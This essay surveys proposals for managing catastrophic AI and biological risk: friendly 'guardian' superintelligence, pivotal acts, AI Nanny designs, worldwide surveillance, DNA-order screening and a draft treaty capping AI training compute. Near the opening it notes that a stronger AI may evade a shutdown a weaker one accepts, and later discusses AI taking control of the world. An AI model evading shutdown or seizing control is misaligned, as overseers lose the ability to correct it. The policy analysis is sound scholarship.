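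The judge would have a difficult job, because someone today could reject a good future for being strange. Yudkowsky imagined Americans in 1800 seeing the year 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery had been a good idea. Yudkowsky was unsure whether a Last Judge would be necessary and said that setting one up safely would not be trivial.

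These safeguards also have to work the first time. Programmers can test them on a weaker AI, but a weaker AI may cooperate with a shutdown that a stronger one would find a way to avoid.

Turchin noticed that the plan is circular, because the best instrument for preventing catastrophe is also the main risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the first three premises are each 70 percent likely to be true, independently of one another. Then there is a 34 percent chance of a friendly guardian, a 36 percent chance of an equally powerful AI with the wrong goals, and a 30 percent chance of an AI too weak to control the world. If the AI were certain to be powerful enough, the chance of a guardian would rise to 49 percent, but the chance of an equally powerful AI with the wrong goals would rise to 51 percent. Making the AI more powerful helps only if its makers are more likely to get its goals right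 than wrong.

### Deciding for everyone

Even a guardian that worked would change the lives of billions of people who had not asked for it. Yudkowsky thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. To find a fair rule, he imagined al-Qaeda terrorists building a superintelligence who sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. They would refuse to adopt his values, but he could advise them to allow for their own errors and to include all of humanity in the extrapolation. They would want to give him the same advice, so he should follow it too. He hoped that if every careful project used this rule, nobody would have a reason to fight over who built the AI.

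This argument replaces people's consent with a prediction of what they would agree to. Yudkowsky thought humans should not do this to each other. In his example, if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's real wishes. Yudkowsky made an exception for AI because humans are bad at extrapolating what others would want and have an evolved tendency to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". But the public would have to trust the programmers' assurance that the AI had neither fault.

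The programmers would also have to make some choices that could not be calculated, such as whose volition to include at the start. Yudkowsky acknowledged that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision". He proposed including everyone alive today and letting them decide whether to add chimpanzees. He rejected an AI that granted each person's own extrapolated wishes, partly because a six-month-old baby might not want to become an adult human. He also thought that a collective system could later turn into an individual one, but not the reverse.

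Häggström demands the approval of a solid majority of the world's people, which would come much closer to actual consent. Yudkowsky's main answer to such worries was that almost any tolerable outcome is better than being dead. That is persuasive if a careless project is about to destroy the world and nobody can stop it by less drastic means. Otherwise, the AI's makers could wait and ask people for their approval.

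### Pivotal acts and the danger of acting alone

Yudkowsky later considered using an early AI for one limited job, without first teaching it everything humans value. The job would be a *pivotal act*, a single drastic action that ends the danger. His usual example is an AI that builds tiny machines to melt all the world's GPUs (the chips used to train AI). He used this example to indicate how much power a pivotal act would need, and did not recommend doing it.

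A limited job is easier to specify than extrapolated volition, and people would keep control of the future afterwards. But an AI that can invent such machines and spread them around the world would already be powerful enough to do enormous harm. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had found an act weak enough to be safe but strong enough to stop every other project from destroying the world.

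The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in an April 2022 post that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone has an AI that could carry it out. A laboratory that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them good reason to distrust it, keep secrets from it and try to finish first. Its own staff may also trust each other less, knowing that their colleagues are willing to take such a step. Critch also denied that whoever builds a powerful AI must stop everyone else themselves. The builders could demonstrate the danger and leave enforcement to governments, which have a better claim to use force.

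The distrust remains a problem even if governments are too slow, as someone who expects only a few months between the first dangerous AI and the next might argue. A more frightened competitor is likely to move faster.

Acting alone is also dangerous for a statistical reason, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the *unilateralist's curse*. When several groups can each take an action without the others' agreement, the most optimistic group decides for everybody.

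Suppose five laboratories could each carry out a pivotal act that would in fact be disastrous. Each studies the plan independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With twenty laboratories it is 88 percent. If at least three of the five had to agree before any could act, the chance would be less than 1 percent.

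Bostrom and his co-authors recommended a principle of conformity, which asks people in this position to give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted but chose not to. Requiring unanimous agreement would be too strict. If each of five laboratories had a 90 percent chance of recognising that an act was good, all five would approve it only 59 percent of the time, whereas at least three would approve it 99 percent of the time.

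In practice, laboratories read the same research and may all make the same mistake, so a vote offers less protection than these numbers imply. Waiting can also be dangerous if another group is about to launch a hostile AI, though that group may well believe its AI is friendly. The curse applies as much to launching a guardian as to melting chips, because the laboratory most likely to launch first is one that overestimates its safety work.

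### Weaker guardians

The computer scientist Ben Goertzel proposed a guardian that would buy time instead of settling the future. Goertzel described it in 2011 as a powerful but limited AI that keeps the planet under control while people work out how to create superintelligence well. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, gives this AI Nanny "mildly superhuman intelligence" and surveillance powers. (The Singularity here means the arrival of AI far beyond human intelligence.)

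The summaries of his design on the Alignment Forum and in GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* include most of these conditions:

- It is somewhat more intelligent than humans.
- It has access to a worldwide surveillance network.
- It controls the world's robots.
- It has strong built-in inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.
- It does not act in ways that most people would oppose if they knew about the action in advance.
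- It reconsiders its interpretation of its goals when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood them.
- It prevents the development of technologies that would interfere with its work.
- It hands over control to a more intelligent AI at a set time, which Goertzel put at no more than 200 years.

He also wanted it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at Yudkowsky's institute, objected that a safe AI Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of friendly AI. Goertzel's own conditions support this objection. To avoid actions that people would oppose if they knew more, the Nanny has to do part of the extrapolated volition calculation. It also needs fixed goals that people can still correct, which is what Yudkowsky was looking for. Two of the conditions may even conflict. The more intelligent successor is the kind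 of technology that could interfere with the Nanny's work, so the Nanny might prevent anyone from building it.

The limit on the Nanny's intelligence is another weak point. *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's views, points out that computers have often gone from below the best humans to far above them in very little time. Engineers would have to stop the Nanny within a narrow range and keep it there. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that AIs with a fixed limit make no difference unless they can defeat unlimited ones or prevent anyone from building them. Otherwise an unlimited AI will appear sooner or later, just as the ace of clubs will if you keep dealing cards from a deck.

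In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin concluded that Goertzel's version was still too intelligent to control easily. He proposed the simplest system that could do the job, a worldwide surveillance state run with narrow AI. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other countries. It would then watch everyone who might build a dangerous AI, predict their actions, and stop them. Turchin saw a limited precedent in China's use of AI against ordinary crime.

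| | Friendly superintelligence | AI Nanny | Narrow AI nanny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Far above human | Slightly above human | Superhuman only at particular tasks |
| Self-modification | Unlimited, with goals preserved | Strongly inhibited | None |
| Powers | Whatever it can invent | Surveillance and robots | Surveillance, prediction and police under human command |
| End date | When humanity's extrapolated volition would replace it | A set time or condition, or never | When people can build a safe superintelligence |
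| Strong enough to stop a superintelligence? | Probably, if it is first | Only before the rival becomes much smarter | Only before anyone builds one |
| Weak enough to be safe? | No, so everything depends on its goals | Doubtful | The software perhaps, but not the people in charge |

The narrow nanny avoids the problem of giving a superintelligence good goals, but it gives one country's secret service power over the whole world, which greatly increases the danger of a lasting dictatorship. The nanny also has to find every project in time, which would be very hard if a small group could build a superintelligence on cheap hardware.

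In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin also considered using a human mind copied into a computer, because it would differ less from humans than other AIs do. Yudkowsky had already written in the 2008 chapter that he expected AI to come first, because copying a brain in enough detail would take more computing power, and probably better brain science, than building an AI, and because making the copy more intelligent could easily drive it insane.

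None of the three is clearly both strong enough and safe. A limited guardian has the best chance if it acts before any superintelligence exists, but then most of its work is surveillance and law enforcement, which governments might be able to do without putting an AI in charge.

### From building a guardian to asking for a halt

Yudkowsky's institute was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2004 he said he hoped it would raise the money, find the people, solve the technical problems, and set a friendly superintelligence in motion before anyone else built a superintelligence carelessly. In a later strategy statement, Yudkowsky and colleagues still treated friendly AI as the main approach and expected a restrictive treaty to be hard to enforce.

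The institute spent most of the next two decades on technical research and on getting other people to work on the problem. From mid-2023 it turned towards policy and public communication, a change it announced in early 2024. By then it thought research on giving AI safe goals was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the institute, set out the new position in May 2025. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would then use it to impose a worldwide halt, which might last for decades. Six months later, the institute published a draft treaty that developed this into a detailed proposal.

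Barnett and Scher also assess a plan much like the old one, but with the United States government building the guardian. It would race to develop advanced AI and use it to take control of AI development everywhere. To succeed, the project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, give its AI safe goals, turn a technical advantage into a decisive one, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control of the AI, war, and permanent bad government as high. For the halt, they rate the risks of loss of control and war as low and that of permanent bad government as medium. These ratings are their own judgements, and they assume that the halt holds.

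In 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed a halt because it required everyone to comply. That is still a serious objection, but inspectors can now look for the many thousands of specialised chips needed to train the most advanced systems. The institute also came to think that building a guardian in time was less realistic than a halt.

Barnett and Scher say that a halt is "not a complete strategy", and they hope a more mature field will eventually build superintelligence safely. The people who end the halt will still have to show that the AI's goals are good and will last, and they will still need some right to decide for everyone else. They would have more time to establish both, provided nobody breaks the halt in secret.

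## Worldwide monitoring of dangerous research

A halt on superintelligence would fail if one hidden project finished the work, and a ban on engineered viruses could fail in the same way. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is a widely discussed argument for being able to watch everyone who might break such a ban. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck.

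Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. He asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, some of the expelled students would have worked out why. Nobody could have collected all the glass in the world, and sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

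### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

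- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- There is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

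Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population (1.2 billion of the 8 billion people now alive), a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything equally bad. Bostrom chose a threshold well short of extinction because a disaster of that size might already justify drastic measures. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think extinction very unlikely. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

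He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Atomic bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | Nuclear arsenals that favour whoever strikes first |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
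| 0 | People cause a disaster by accident because a technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A weapon does not have to be very easy to make to threaten civilisation if a single use is destructive enough. Suppose five semi-skilled people could make one in a year. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but Bostrom would expect civilisation to be destroyed within a few years if it were a germ that could kill billions after one release. This is why the discussion of monitoring is mostly about biology.

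Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, although delaying particular technologies could help. Changing motives would do little against small groups. He estimates that halving the number of people who would devastate civilisation if they could, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, might reduce the risk from them by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many of them it would take. If the number could be anything from one to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the residual would prevent the devastation in only about 6 percent of cases.

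The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means stopping people before they act, while global governance would restrain states and make each of them police its own territory.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very effective policing might look like, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The name is deliberately Orwellian. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where an AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors.

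Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He supposes the technology might reach that price, but does not derive the figure from a costed design. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a black ball to appear before building such a system. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next how anyone could use it to kill millions, but the system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused.

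Readers disagree about whether he recommends this. Critics point to the paper's opening summary, where he writes that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. They read this as a recommendation to anyone who expects technology that makes mass destruction easy. Defenders reply that he offers only a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance, one that other considerations might outweigh.

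"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" supports Bostrom's defenders. He writes that the strength of the hypothesis as a reason for more surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that it is true, and that he has not settled whether stronger surveillance would be desirable overall. But he also says he will discuss "almost nothing" of the potential downsides because they are already well known, so the paper cannot show that a roadmap should include a panopticon.

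### False alarms and missed plotters

The numbers in this example are not Bostrom's. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an act of mass destruction. (Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is willing to do this and impossible to deter, which would be over 8,000 people.) A surveillance system that detects 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would catch 990 plotters, miss ten, and flag about 8 million innocent people.

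Each flagged person has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being a plotter. Bostrom thinks that if easily made bombs had already ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate about eighty times lower than the one in the example.

Police could investigate flagged people instead of locking them up. If one investigator could clear 50 people a year, 8 million cases would need 160,000 investigators, which a world authority could probably afford. But a system that watches people continuously can make new mistakes every day. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of people each day, clearing them would take nearly 60 million investigators.

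The ten missed plotters are a worse problem if a single success is fatal. A system that stops each plotter with 99 percent probability has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of stopping all 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, a system could miss only about one plotter in 100,000. If another 1,000 plotters appeared every year, even that system would have only a 37 percent chance of stopping everyone for a century. Surveillance that is adequate for a short period of danger may therefore fall far short if the danger is permanent.

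The requirement is less severe if most plotters would fail anyway. If only ten of the 1,000 had the skill to succeed, a miss rate of one in 1,000 would give the same 99 percent chance. Combining separate checks can also lower the miss rate. Three checks that each miss one plot in 50 would together miss one in 125,000 if their mistakes were independent, though a plotter who knows how to avoid one check may know how to avoid the others. Still, the lower miss rate is a good argument for combining several modest kinds of monitoring, which Bostrom also suggests as a sensible place to start.

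### People, materials and research

Watching people is the most intrusive kind of monitoring, but also the most general, because the watchers don't have to know in advance which weapon to look for. Monitoring materials and equipment leaves most people alone. It suits highly enriched uranium, which few people have a lawful use for, and may suit the specialised chips in AI data centres. It would be useless against a weapon made from common materials, such as a bomb that needed only glass and a battery.

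Research is the hardest thing to monitor because an inspector has to judge what an experiment will produce and what other people could do with it. The same experiment can lead to a medicine or a weapon. For example, researchers studying how a new tuberculosis drug works may grow the bacteria in the drug until resistant ones appear, then look for the gene that changed. This can help doctors choose treatments, but it also produces a drug-resistant strain that somebody could release.

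Research also produces knowledge, and an inspector cannot seize a method published in a journal the way they can seize a vial.

### Checking orders for DNA

The best-developed monitoring in biology applies to a material, synthetic DNA. A laboratory orders DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company that makes it. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks the customer before filling, delaying or refusing the order.

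Many companies screen DNA orders voluntarily. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from those that don't. Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

The United States took a step in that direction on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a policy for everyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes the main rules. Recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every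 order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), and report any they flag. The machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy exempts private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money. A Senate bill would make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). When NTI wrote about the policy a week after its release, Congress had passed neither this bill nor a similar one in the House.

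*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news article about the policy, reports several other gaps that experts have pointed out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, which the policy does not cover, and about ways of altering DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

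Plotters could also order DNA from abroad. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which recommends putting screening on the agenda for US-China talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty, foreign companies might adopt American screening rules to keep their access to the American market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

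Gammack adds that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it does the same harm but no longer resembles anything in the databases. The official American standard was due to shift in October from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does. Ram (2026) observed in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared eleven days before the deadline. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do can be a research problem in itself, so even monitoring materials may require the kind of judgement that makes research hard to monitor.

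In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as victory by 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers would screen their orders and customers, and 90 percent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Almost one supplier in five could still be checking nothing, which is very far from missing only one plot in 100,000, so they also want to prevent plotters from finding out which suppliers are lax.

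The comparison is a little unfair to screening, because a plotter who approaches the wrong supplier may come to the FBI's attention, and one who gets the DNA still has to turn it into a working pathogen. Screening is useful as one of several checks, but it can't stop every plot by itself.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

A second American policy, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which could give a virus or other biological agent harmful new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or escape the immune system. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, while the new ones may apply to any biological agent. Institutions must assess all their life-science research,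 including work that nobody had thought risky, and an independent body reviews borderline cases.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the policy, including the responsibility it places on the scientist who leads each project. Making the lead scientist responsible is sensible if the danger is carelessness, since this person usually knows the work best. It protects much less against a lead scientist who intends harm and can lie about the project.

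Other scientists fear that the rules will stop useful work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight. He thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The government had already paused 40 projects in 2025, and they remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials have also halted some antibody studies that had no direct connection with pathogens.

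If the critics are right about these projects, they are false alarms, and the harm goes beyond an investigator's wasted time because people can die when a treatment is delayed. The policy also does not cover most privately funded research, which the government could not regulate without Congress.

### The campaign against mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins from the same form. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms, and nobody knows how to make one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the microbes that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists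 called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria and on funders not to support such work.

The campaign has had some success. A footnote in the July policy lists the creation of mirror organisms among the research that the American government will not fund. But Huxiu reports that no government has banned the work by law, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is justified at this stage.

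Nobody uses mirror bacteria today, so a ban on creating them would disrupt little current research. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to allow. Chemists make mirror-image molecules as possible medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of their methods could also help someone build a mirror cell.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a systematic map of possible technologies that shows which ones lead to which others. People could use it to identify the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom calls black balls, and avoid developing them. Ćirković compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who can find a fault without monitoring every part. The warning about mirror bacteria suggests that scientists can sometimes identify such dangers in advance. A complete map would be far more difficult to make, and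 it could help someone planning an attack find a dangerous technology. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk by spreading dangerous information.

### Are enough people dangerous?

Very few people want to destroy civilisation, and those who do may not be able to. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks in the 1990s are not known to have killed anyone, although its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Bostrom cites the cult and al-Qaeda as evidence that the motive exists, since both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

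So far, people with this motive have lacked the skill to achieve their aim. The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns a technology that would make that skill unnecessary, so the past record doesn't refute it. The record does suggest that no such technology is available yet.

Robin Hanson asked for better evidence when the paper first circulated in 2018. In a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that individuals and small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. The deadliest weapons have become far more powerful, but by one index a nuclear weapon is about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47, and it needs a large support team.

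This is good evidence against the claim that small groups are already becoming steadily more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, because a black ball could arrive suddenly. Szilard, for example, had his idea on the day he read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine".

Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Some very unlikely disasters would call for more government and others for less, and he thought it might be very hard to weigh them against each other. He wanted researchers to look for overlooked harms of global governance as well as overlooked benefits.

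### Could defences keep up?

Vaccines, masks and better hospitals might make surveillance unnecessary. Gronvall argues for spending more on vaccines and preparedness, which would help against any pandemic, natural or man-made. These measures also protect people without monitoring them.

Bostrom can reply that, by his definition, a weapon is not a black ball if defences can prevent devastation under the present world order. But the disagreement is then about whether any black balls exist, and a critic who expects cheap vaccines to keep up with cheap viruses has a reason to doubt that they do.

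The more substantial reply is that defence takes longer than attack. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, while defenders have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Even if the vaccine were invented on the same day as the weapon, people would be unprotected until they received it. This is why differential technological development matters, and Bostrom would speed up work on outbreak monitoring and better air filtration. These defences deserve priority over a panopticon because they are useful even if the hypothesis is false.

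### Would surveillance create more plotters?

Ćirković argues that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of these people. Heavier surveillance and policing might then produce more of them, which would seem to justify still heavier surveillance. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He recommends resisting totalitarianism and deradicalising potential attackers.

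His main illustration comes from a novel, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. He acknowledges that the novel also contains a counterexample, since Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by extreme environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo is a real counterexample, because it developed in a democracy.

In the earlier example, 1,000 plotters are free to act without surveillance, and a system that catches 99 percent of them leaves ten. If resentment of the system increased the number of plotters tenfold, it would still leave only 100. The number would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. But if the system caught only half of the plotters, doubling their number would be enough. Ćirković's objection is therefore strongest against surveillance that is harsh but not very effective, which is probably what most governments would build first.

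### Who watches the watchers?

Whoever controls the cameras could use them for their own purposes. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots defeat rebellions and make ordinary people afraid to say anything unusual. His argument supports suppressing only acts that almost everyone strongly opposes, such as releasing a plague. But a government could change the list of forbidden acts and use the same equipment to detect people preparing a protest.

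Leaving the system on standby does not remove this danger. Bostrom calls it "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch the system on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. This is possible, but people in a panic could also expand the careful system. Its safeguards would work only as long as those in power respected them, and a world dictatorship that overcame them might be impossible to remove.

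Domestic surveillance also does little to restrain the governments that run it. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely and had one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Bostrom thinks stronger control at home could make conflict between states more likely if those states have no reliable way to settle their disputes. Governments would also have to accept inspection of their own laboratories and arsenals.

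## International control: what must be counted, inspected and forbidden

Before governments can inspect each other's laboratories and arsenals, they have to agree on what the inspectors may look for and what happens if they find it. An international control regime has six parts:

- The *scope* is what states may not do.
- *Thresholds* are measurable lines between forbidden and permitted work.
- *Declarations* are the reports that states make about their own activities.
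- *Inspection* means checking those reports and looking for things that nobody reported.
- The *response* is what other states may do about a violation.
- *Exit* rules set out how a state may leave and what it must give up.

### Bombs and germs

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect other nuclear work. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

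The plan failed largely over who should move first. The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. The Soviet Union had no bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first, and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. The same difficulty arises whenever one state is ahead in a technology, because that state has to give up its advantage in return for a promise.

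The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires less and has been in force since 1970. It lets five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The other parties promise not to acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear facilities. The agency counts physical material. States report how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and inspectors check whether the material matches the reports. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

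Checking declared material does not reveal a secret stock. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large weapons programme while passing its regular inspections. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. The agency also uses tips from national intelligence services, which helped it in North Korea and Iran. North Korea later left the treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

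Four more states have acquired nuclear weapons in half a century. That is a fairly good record for nuclear arms control, but a ban on superintelligence might fail if even one state built it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Diplomats later spent years negotiating a system of verification, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Members exchange reports to build confidence, but the convention does not require this.

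Germs are also harder to count than uranium, because the same work on them can serve medicine or war and a dangerous stock may fit in a freezer. Whether states could control AI depends a great deal on whether building it requires large plants, as making plutonium does, or can be done on a small scale, as growing germs can.

### The draft agreement of 2025

The fullest current text, a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats AI like plutonium. Under it, inspectors count the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI.

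The draft bars parties from developing superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and from permitting work that brings superintelligence materially closer. It sets thresholds by amount of computing rather than by ability, because nobody can reliably predict what an AI will be able to do before training it. Computing is counted in FLOPs, and each FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

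| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, access to code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques from an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop work that companies already do. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. People could keep using those models, since many are public and nobody can recall them, but they could not retrain them heavily. Scher and colleagues compare the ban to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of warships. A technical body could allow exceptions, such as for medicine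 or self-driving cars.

Under the hardware rules, any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. States would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but smaller clusters might have to move.

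Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the training thresholds. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. But at the same speed, 100 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Somebody with 100 chips could therefore have a good chance of breaking the strictest training limit unnoticed. Scher and colleagues believe an AI of that size would not be dangerous with the methods of 2025, so this matters only if methods improve.

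An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The technical body's director-general could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. In November 2025 they wrote that the political will did not exist, though in the 2026 conference version they point to a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people. They sketch a gradual route that starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China and confidence-building measures, and later brings in other states. They also list steps governments could take immediately, such as setting up hotlines, tracking chips and sharing the locations of large data centres.

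Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt once researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in giving AI safe goals and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence.

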